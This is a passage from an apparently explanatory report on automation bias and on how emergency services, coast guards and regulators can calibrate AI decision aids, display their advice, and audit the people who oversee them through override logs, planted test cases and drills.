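People corrected almost completely for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence. They had much more trouble when the confidence figures were reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% of people were right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

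An emergency service is unlikely to buy an aid whose scores are entirely reversed, but even a calibrated aid's scores can be reversed among the calls a dispatcher already doubts. Human-aligned calibration is meant to solve this problem.

Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can learn to correct the figures, designers may be able to accept more miscalibration. That would be unwise in an emergency service, because the experiment made learning unusually easy. Someone who used the figures perfectly would have been right 97% of the time, the error never changed, and feedback was instant.

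The Copenhagen dispatch centre, by contrast, had only about five cardiac-arrest alerts a day. If ten dispatchers shared them equally, each would need 100 days to see 50, and would also have to find out what happened to every patient. A software update could change what the figure meant and force them to start again. It is safer to correct the figure before it reaches the screen.

### Explanations

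An explanation should help an operator notice bad advice, but it can also make bad advice more convincing. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, which was either text written by a language model or a heatmap of the features that mattered most. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

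Cohen and colleagues then compared formats in separate groups of 20 people. One experiment used visual puzzles, and another used verbal logic questions from a law-school entrance test. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. The table shows some of the formats. The accuracy in its first row can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Task, and what accompanied the AI's answer | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
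|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal logic, nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal logic, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, the differences between formats could easily be due to chance. On the logic questions, the AI-written explanation was clearly better than the other formats, including explanations by human experts (55.5%), and people who had it did better than the AI. It likely helped there because readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, which is harder to do with a description of a visual pattern. Readers who had the AI's explanation still missed more than half of its mistakes on the logic questions.

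The best format also depends on how often the aid is wrong. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right on 90% of the visual puzzles, those given explanations would score 77% and those given probabilities 72%, which reverses the order in the table. An experiment in which the AI gets four answers in ten wrong favours formats that make people sceptical, but most services would not buy an aid that inaccurate.

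### Evidence without a verdict

Another option is to show operators what the aid found and let them draw the conclusion. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI assistance with no assistance on the same fact-checking task as before, giving each to a separate group of about 70 online participants. The main results concern the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

People who saw only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. None of the other formats produced a statistically significant improvement. When the AI had reached the wrong verdict, seeing the evidence did not detectably lower accuracy. People who saw it were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unassisted people.

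People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence did better when the AI was right (84–86%, compared with 79.3% for evidence alone). But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Showing only a verdict and a confidence figure also misled people. Showing arguments for both sides together neither helped nor harmed them.

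A confidence display did help in the icing experiment, but there pilots could use it to judge when to be more careful and when to be less so. On these 280 sentences the AI's confidence was never above 62%, so the figure could serve only as a general warning, and the verdict beside it may have had more influence.

When Jain and colleagues later went back to the same pool of participants, evidence no longer helped people on the difficult sentences, and the full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were with no help. By then, the pool's unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%.

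For a sepsis warning, the evidence might be the temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results behind the score. A nurse would need time to read them, and the choice of which ones to show could be misleading. Hiding the verdict would also waste good advice when the aid's confidence is high and it is usually right. The fact-checking results support showing evidence alone only in doubtful cases, and mainly to people still learning the task.

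### Judging before seeing the advice

An operator who sees the aid's answer first may never form an independent one. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to prevent this, which they called cognitive forcing. People either decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, saw it only if they asked, or had to wait for it. The experiment compared these designs with two kinds of explanation and with no AI.

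The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did. But as Buçinca and colleagues had predicted, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A service that introduces such a design should therefore expect complaints and not treat them as evidence that the design has failed.

Holding back the advice until people have formed their own opinion adds more time in some jobs than in others. Radiologists form an opinion of a scan anyway, so showing them the AI's marks afterwards may add only a few seconds. In Copenhagen, dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise a cardiac arrest, so a compulsory half-minute wait would add almost 30% while the patient went without treatment. A dispatcher could instead record a first impression with one key while continuing to listen. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide might not have time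 even for that.

Later work only partly supports the idea. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested cognitive forcing designs with people who wrote answers with an AI's help. The designs did not always prevent the harm from false AI text, and some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's conflicting one to it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance.

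Answering first may also make people stick to their own mistakes. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates, with confidence figures and explanations, and could change its own. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer 3.9% of the time, more often than they abandoned a correct answer of their own for a wrong one (1.7%).

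Teams failed to adopt the correct answer most often, 64.5% of the time, when they were wrong and one of the AI systems had made the same mistake. Every team answered before seeing the AI's answers, so the tournament can't show whether answering first made these failures more common.

Many laboratory studies include this safeguard without describing it as one. In 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, people made a decision before seeing the advice and could then revise it. Operators who see the advice from the start may rely on it more than those participants did.

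### Can operators use a language model's stated confidence?

A planner or doctor who asks a language model how sure it is will get a number. In the quiz tournaments, that number mattered most when a team and an AI system disagreed, but choosing between their answers by the system's stated confidence was hardly better than chance.

On one question, one AI system answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. The systems came from different builders, so their confidence figures weren't comparable. Sound reasoning in an explanation was a sign that the answer was right, but superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations, swayed players more.

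Even a calibrated figure can overstate how reliable the aid is when it disagrees with the user, because the figure is an average that includes many easy questions on which they agree. An alarm is likewise less reliable than its average when it contradicts the operator.

The tournament systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have since been replaced by much stronger models. The result therefore does not measure how today's models perform, and better accuracy alone would not make their stated confidence calibrated.

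A model's confidence can also be estimated from how often it gives the same answer. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. This figure was fairly well calibrated, but each answer requires many runs, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still get a high confidence score. Staff have no good reason to apply an action threshold to a model's stated 90% until their service has compared the model's figures with outcomes on the kind of question the service handles.

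### Maps and cones

A map has to show many probabilities at once, and readers can mistake features of the drawing for features of the world. The cone on a hurricane forecast map widens with time because forecast errors grow, but it can look as if the storm itself is growing. Its sharp edge also suggests a boundary between danger and safety. If forecast errors follow a bell curve in every direction, the storm is a third as likely to be at a given point on the edge of one of the circles that make up the cone as at that circle's centre, and almost as likely to be at a point just outside the edge as at one just inside.

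The line down the middle of the cone causes a different mistake. In August 2004 the line for Hurricane Charley pointed towards Tampa, but the storm came ashore farther south, near Punta Gorda, which was inside the cone. People had concentrated on the line and paid too little attention to the area around it, according to *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007).

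Hurricane forecasts can show many possible tracks instead of a cone. *Effects of Ensemble and Summary Displays on Interpretations of Geospatial Uncertainty Data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) found that people could mistake the cone's width for the size of the storm, and that separate tracks gave them a better idea of how the probability was spread. But people judging one place could give too much weight to a single track that crossed it. A county official assessing the risk to one town would do better with a probability for that town.

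Search maps can cause similar mistakes. The most probable cell is red even if its probability is only 2%, so a planner may feel more certain than the map justifies. Splitting each cell into four also cuts a typical cell's probability to a quarter, even though nobody has learned anything new about the boat. Adding up the probability inside a proposed search area avoids both problems. When a planner sees that a rectangle has a 35% chance of containing the boat, the 65% chance that the boat is elsewhere is hard to overlook.

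### Do these results apply to emergency staff?

Most of the evidence comes from people with no expertise in the task. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, only two used participants with relevant expertise, and most were set in education, business or leisure. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six, so a promising display often fails even among volunteers.

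Emergency staff also have information that the aid lacks, work under time pressure, and use aids whose errors may be much rarer or more frequent than in an experiment. The same displays suited the fact-checking volunteers less well after some practice, so the best format for a beginner may not be the best for a dispatcher with ten years' experience.

The direction of an effect is more likely than its size to carry over from experiments to practice. Professional pilots and radiologists follow false advice as students do, though experience sometimes protects them. The icing experiments are the best guide for emergency services, because trained pilots had to act while the situation was changing. The results support showing how the aid's confidence varies, and describing the problem as well as recommending an action. Support is weaker for showing evidence without a recommendation, or for requiring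 people to make their own judgement before they see the advice. Both approaches need testing on the staff who would use them.

Such tests are hard to arrange. The Canadian combat-identification project planned one under operational conditions but cancelled it because the team could not find a military exercise that allowed a fair comparison. Ambulance services may find these tests easier to run, since they could replay recorded calls to their own dispatchers with different displays. They could also keep the aid's errors as rare as in real work.

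## What does effective oversight of such advice require?

Many rules let an organisation use a risky algorithm only if a person can overrule it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies require, so the policies make faulty tools look acceptable without fixing them.

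### Green's argument and the replies

Suppose an agency is considering a tool that makes 100 serious mistakes a year. It would never let the tool run unsupervised, but approves it because staff will review every output and should catch 90 of the mistakes. In practice they catch 20, so 80 mistakes a year go uncorrected instead of 10. When one of these mistakes harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the output.

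The claim that people can't check such advice has good support, but it isn't true everywhere. Pilots shut down healthy engines because of a false message, and most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled. Yet call workers in Allegheny County resisted many faulty scores because they could read the family records before deciding. Many reviewers don't have time for that. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

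The argument also works only if the promise of review is what gets the tool adopted. That fits a risk score that could make decisions by itself, but not SAROPS, which can't draw a map until a planner supplies the scenarios and their weights.

Defenders of a flawed tool can also argue that decisions may be worse without it. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, people with AI did better on average than people alone, so an agency that refuses the tool may go back to staff who make even more mistakes. This can be a good reason to adopt the tool, but it doesn't show that anyone is catching its errors.

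Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it. Public approval could be slow, which matters to a coast guard whose old software is about to stop working. The demand for evidence is easier to defend. If an ambulance service tells the public that its dispatchers will catch the software's mistakes, it should be able to say how many they caught in a test.

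### Europe: awareness of automation bias

The European Union's AI Act treats software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for ambulances as "high-risk". Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

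None of this applies yet. Most high-risk systems were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists individually, including emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then get a grace period, which ends early if their design changes significantly.

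Making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. In Skitka's experiments, a lesson about the bias reduced the number of false instructions that students obeyed but didn't help them notice what the aid had missed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law focuses on AI suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier's warning in the manual doesn't change how many calls an ambulance service assigns to each dispatcher.

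Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards should refer to the state of research on automation bias. There is still time to do this, since the European standard on logging and human oversight was in development when Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, published its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) last December.

### The United States: is there time to check?

American law exempts clinical software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on them. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the criteria, but it is guidance and not binding law.

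Under the FDA guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. But if the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains a focus of regulation. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), by two FDA officials, lists alarms for sepsis and stroke among the regulated software.

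The FDA has in effect accepted Green's point for urgent decisions, because it doesn't treat a hurried clinician as a substitute for regulating the software. But the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

For exempt software, the FDA recommends telling clinicians what data the developers used, how the software performed in validation studies, and whether any inputs for the current patient are missing or unexpected. A similar warning about inputs might have revealed the database fault in Allegheny County.

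### The U.S. Coast Guard: drills and discretion

Coast Guard policy deals mainly with the people who use the software. The U.S. Coast Guard (2009) required each qualified planner, in its search manual, to complete at least two SAROPS exercises every quarter. Anyone who fell behind had to requalify, which included working supervised watches. The Coast Guard also warned planners that a SAROPS plan for finding a person in fast-changing currents might look wrong, and told them to examine such a plan carefully before rejecting it.

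By May 2025, U.S. Coast Guard policy required planners and mission coordinators, the officers in charge of individual cases, to each complete three drift scenarios, including a national scenario that headquarters issues every quarter. They had to do these drills in SAROPS 3.0, although they could use only version 2.5 in real searches. The drills prepared them for the switch to 3.0 but gave them no practice with the version they would use in a real search before then.

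The U.S. Coast Guard notice of February 2026 that left mission coordinators to judge how serious each call was also created a new qualification for people who plan and manage searches. Existing planners received it automatically but must complete its requirements within three years or before they transfer to another unit, whichever comes first. The notice also reinstated rules on keeping skills current, which the Coast Guard had waived in December 2024, and set a deadline of 30 September 2026 for meeting them. Coordinators therefore received wider discretion almost eight months before they had to show that their skills were up to date.

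The new discretion may prevent needless searches, but it requires the kind of judgement that went wrong in the Channel. Drift scenarios mainly give coordinators practice in planning a search, so they need separate drills for the earlier decision about whether a call is an emergency. Overseers also need a record of the calls that coordinators classed as less serious and what happened to the callers.

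### Britain after the Channel disaster

The Cranston Inquiry made 18 recommendations, including regular checks on whether HM Coastguard has enough staff and vessels, better technology for sorting out duplicate reports, and joint exercises with other rescue services. It also recommended frequent training against "normalcy bias", the tendency to assume that a situation is less serious than it is. It did not explicitly recommend that HM Coastguard score its search plans against outcomes.

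In its interim response of July 2026, the Department for Transport accepted all 15 of the recommendations it considered operational. Some changes predate the inquiry's report. Dover had gained 24 staff by May 2022, and every watch now has two team leaders, one of them solely for small boats. Staff also give each caller a unique identifier, which they match to a boat when rescuers reach it. That check could have exposed the false belief about Charlie, because its callers would have remained unmatched after the *Valiant* picked up the other boats.

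The training is less reassuring. Since 2013, eight years before the disaster, the course that every mission coordinator takes has covered confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. HM Coastguard added compulsory training on normalcy bias in April 2024, but the government's response includes no test results showing that staff now make fewer such mistakes.

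The government has postponed its answer to the other three recommendations, which concern legislation, the ownership of rescue vessels, and an independent body to assess HM Coastguard regularly. The independent body comes closest to what Green proposes. The inquiry found defects in the department's oversight of the agency that runs HM Coastguard, so there is a strong case for giving that oversight to someone else.

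### Scoring the aid on local cases

A service can save each probability when the aid issues it and later compare it with the outcome. This would catch an aid that has gone out of date or never suited the local population. One national figure isn't enough, because the same score can mean different things in different places, as it did with the updated sepsis model.

Large calibration errors show up within a few hundred cases. If an aid gives each of 200 calls a 10% chance of being a real emergency and is well calibrated, about 20 will be real, and there is only about a 1% chance that more than 30 will be. Forty real emergencies would be strong evidence that the aid's probabilities were too low. Search planners have far fewer cases, so coast guards would have to pool their first maps over several years to run the containment tests that nobody appears to have published.

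It is harder to learn what happened when nobody responded. A service can't trace every caller it turned away, but it can trace a random sample. Suppose it follows up 200 of 10,000 dismissed calls and finds two real emergencies. The best estimate is 100 among all 10,000, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 360. The range is wide, but without the follow-up the service might have assumed it had missed none.

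### An override log

A useful log records the aid's output, the operator's own probability estimate, what the operator did and why, and the outcome once it is known. In search planning, it should also record every change to the inputs, so that an investigator can tell whether a change reflected new evidence or an attempt to make the map look right. The Dover coordinator's conclusion about Charlie was not written down, so nobody could check it.

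In an invented example, an ambulance service's decision aid gives a call a 10% chance of cardiac arrest and recommends a full response. The dispatcher hears the patient answering questions, enters a probability of 1%, and decides not to send a full response. After a year, the log contains 160 overrides with these same two probabilities, each recorded with one of two reasons.

| Reason for the override | Overrides | Arrests expected at 10% | Actual arrests | Aid's Brier score | Dispatchers' Brier score |
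|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient heard speaking | 80 | 8 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Caller seemed to be exaggerating | 80 | 8 | 9 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Both | 160 | 16 | 10 | 0.060 | 0.061 |

Lower Brier scores are better. Overall, the overrides appear to have made almost no difference, but their value depended on the dispatcher's reason. Dispatchers who heard the patient speaking had information that the aid had not taken into account. If the true arrest rate in those calls had been 10%, the chance of one arrest or none would have been only about 0.2%. Dispatchers who thought the caller was exaggerating had no such advantage, since arrests in those calls were about as common as the aid predicted.

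Weighing the two kinds of error leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the service's action threshold is 5%, so it considers a missed arrest 19 times as bad as a needless response. The first group of overrides avoided 79 needless responses and missed one arrest, a net gain equivalent to avoiding 60 needless responses. The second avoided 71 and missed nine arrests, a net loss equivalent to making 100 needless responses. The service should keep allowing the first kind of override and tell dispatchers to stop making the second. It could also ask the developer to make the aid recognise a patient's voice.

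The service should fix the list of reasons for overriding the aid in advance. An analyst who sorts the overrides after seeing the outcomes can find a group that did well by luck. The service should also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the dispatcher followed the aid. If only overrides require an explanation, a busy dispatcher can save time by agreeing with the aid.

Search planners can score their overrides by saving the probability map before and after each change. Once the boat is found, an analyst compares the probabilities the two maps gave to its location. Suppose that in three cases the planner's changes multiplied this probability by 4, 0.5 and 0.1. The product is 0.2, so the original maps gave the three locations a combined probability five times higher, even though the planner could cite the first case as a success. Three cases are too few to judge a planner. Boats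 found by chance provide the fairest test of overrides, as they do of any search map.

### What does a low override rate mean?

Green warns that override rates can mislead, because an organisation that rarely overrides its software may have excellent software or inattentive staff. Two hypothetical centres, for example, might each override 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations.

| | Centre A | Centre B |
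|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 16 (80%) | 2 (2%) |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 4 (0.4%) | 18 (2%) |
| Wrong decisions after review | 8 | 116 |

In Centre A, staff cut the number of mistakes from 20 to eight. In Centre B, they override correct and incorrect recommendations at the same rate, as they would if they chose at random, and get worse results than the software would alone. An overseer can distinguish the centres by the shares of wrong and of correct recommendations that staff overrode, but not by the overall override rate. The overall rate also couldn't distinguish the bail judges who beat the algorithm from those who didn't.

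Operators can also be inattentive when the aid is good. If the software makes only two mistakes in 1,000 cases and staff miss both, the results still look excellent, and the service won't discover the problem until an update makes the software worse. To look for earlier signs, it can record whether operators opened any other evidence before agreeing, or what they thought before they saw the advice. But opening a record doesn't prove that anyone read it, so the service also needs to put deliberate errors in the advice and check whether staff notice them.

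### Planted test cases

A supervisor can insert cases with known answers into ordinary work, including some with deliberately wrong advice. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. These tests can reveal inattention before a real error does. A few are enough to find a serious problem, since an operator who would normally catch half of the aid's errors has only a 3% chance of missing five in a row.

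The experiments on automation bias show that planting errors in the advice can expose over-reliance, even among professionals, but they don't show that regular testing makes people more attentive at work. A fair test must include some evidence that contradicts the advice, so that the operator has a way to notice the error. Planted errors should be rare, because people who expect frequent mistakes behave differently from people who have seen none for months. A planted emergency must never take a dispatcher away from a real one, so an ambulance service would do better to replay old calls during quiet periods or training.

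The U.S. Coast Guard's national scenario could serve as a test of this kind. Every planner receives the same facts, so headquarters could compare the scenario weights, detection estimates and search areas they choose. Wide disagreement would show that the map depends heavily on who is on duty. If the scenario came from an old case in which searchers found the boat, headquarters could also check whose maps gave its actual location a high probability. Some scenarios should contain a false assumption, such as a wrong time for a fall overboard, so that headquarters can see which planners question the witness again. Patriot crews, who had practised little with false alarms, could have benefited from similar drills.

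### A second person who questions the assumptions

If one reviewer misses 40% of an aid's errors, two such reviewers working independently would both miss only 16%. But if the second accepts the first one's conclusion, the pair still misses 40%. The second reviewer should therefore start from the original reports and reach a view before hearing the first reviewer's.

The AI Act requires something like this only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, except in police and border work where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

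Experimental support for adding a second reviewer is weak. Pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka's flight simulator, though the second person had little time to check anything. Real cases suggest what a reviewer with time could do. In the search for John Aldridge, Pete Winters questioned the crewmate again. At Dover, the senior officer who should have reviewed the coordinator's decisions could have asked what the team would expect to see if Charlie's passengers were in the water.

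Written guidance can't replace this person. The U.S. Coast Guard's 2009 manual told planners to check buoys and other fixed objects that a missing person might reach, but four years later, the planners looking for Aldridge still assumed he was drifting.

### Enough staff and time

A service can calculate whether its staff have time to do the checking it promises. Suppose an aid raises 30 alerts an hour, each alert takes five minutes to check, and two operators can each spend half of every hour checking. They can check 12 alerts an hour, or 40%. The service can add staff, raise the alert threshold or check only the most doubtful cases, but it shouldn't tell regulators that a person reviews every alert.

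The Cranston Inquiry attributed the flawed decisions at Dover partly to the extreme pressure on staff and the lack of supervision. Limits on working hours give only partial protection. The U.S. Coast Guard's 2009 manual limited planners to 12 hours of continuous watch in any 24, but the Dover coordinator's shift, worked without a break, would have met that limit. Staff also need to be able to share what they know. HM Coastguard says that since January 2024 it has not had to split the management of small-boat incidents between centres.

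Operators need something to check the advice against, and more staff will not help them without it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed a link to the wider air picture more than another person watching the same screen.

### Practice without the software

When SAROPS froze during the search for Aldridge, an officer had to choose the next line by eye. The 2009 manual still allowed planning by hand as an alternative, but that method is of little use to a planner who hasn't practised it.

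In a realistic drill, an instructor would stop the program halfway through a case and leave the planner with the last saved map, a chart and the latest wind and current. If the current runs at half a knot and the last map is three hours old, the planner has to shift the likely area by one and a half nautical miles and then allow for the wind. The planner must also remember which areas crews have searched and how well. After the planner chooses the next search area, the instructor can restart the program and calculate how much lower the probability of success is with the hand-drawn plan than with the program's. The service could also use the result to decide how often to save maps and search records outside the program.

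This practice may also help when the software is working, by giving new planners some of the experience that the call workers in Allegheny County had before their software arrived. A planner who has worked out a drift by hand has some idea of how far a raft should have travelled, and so may notice when the program puts it in the wrong place.
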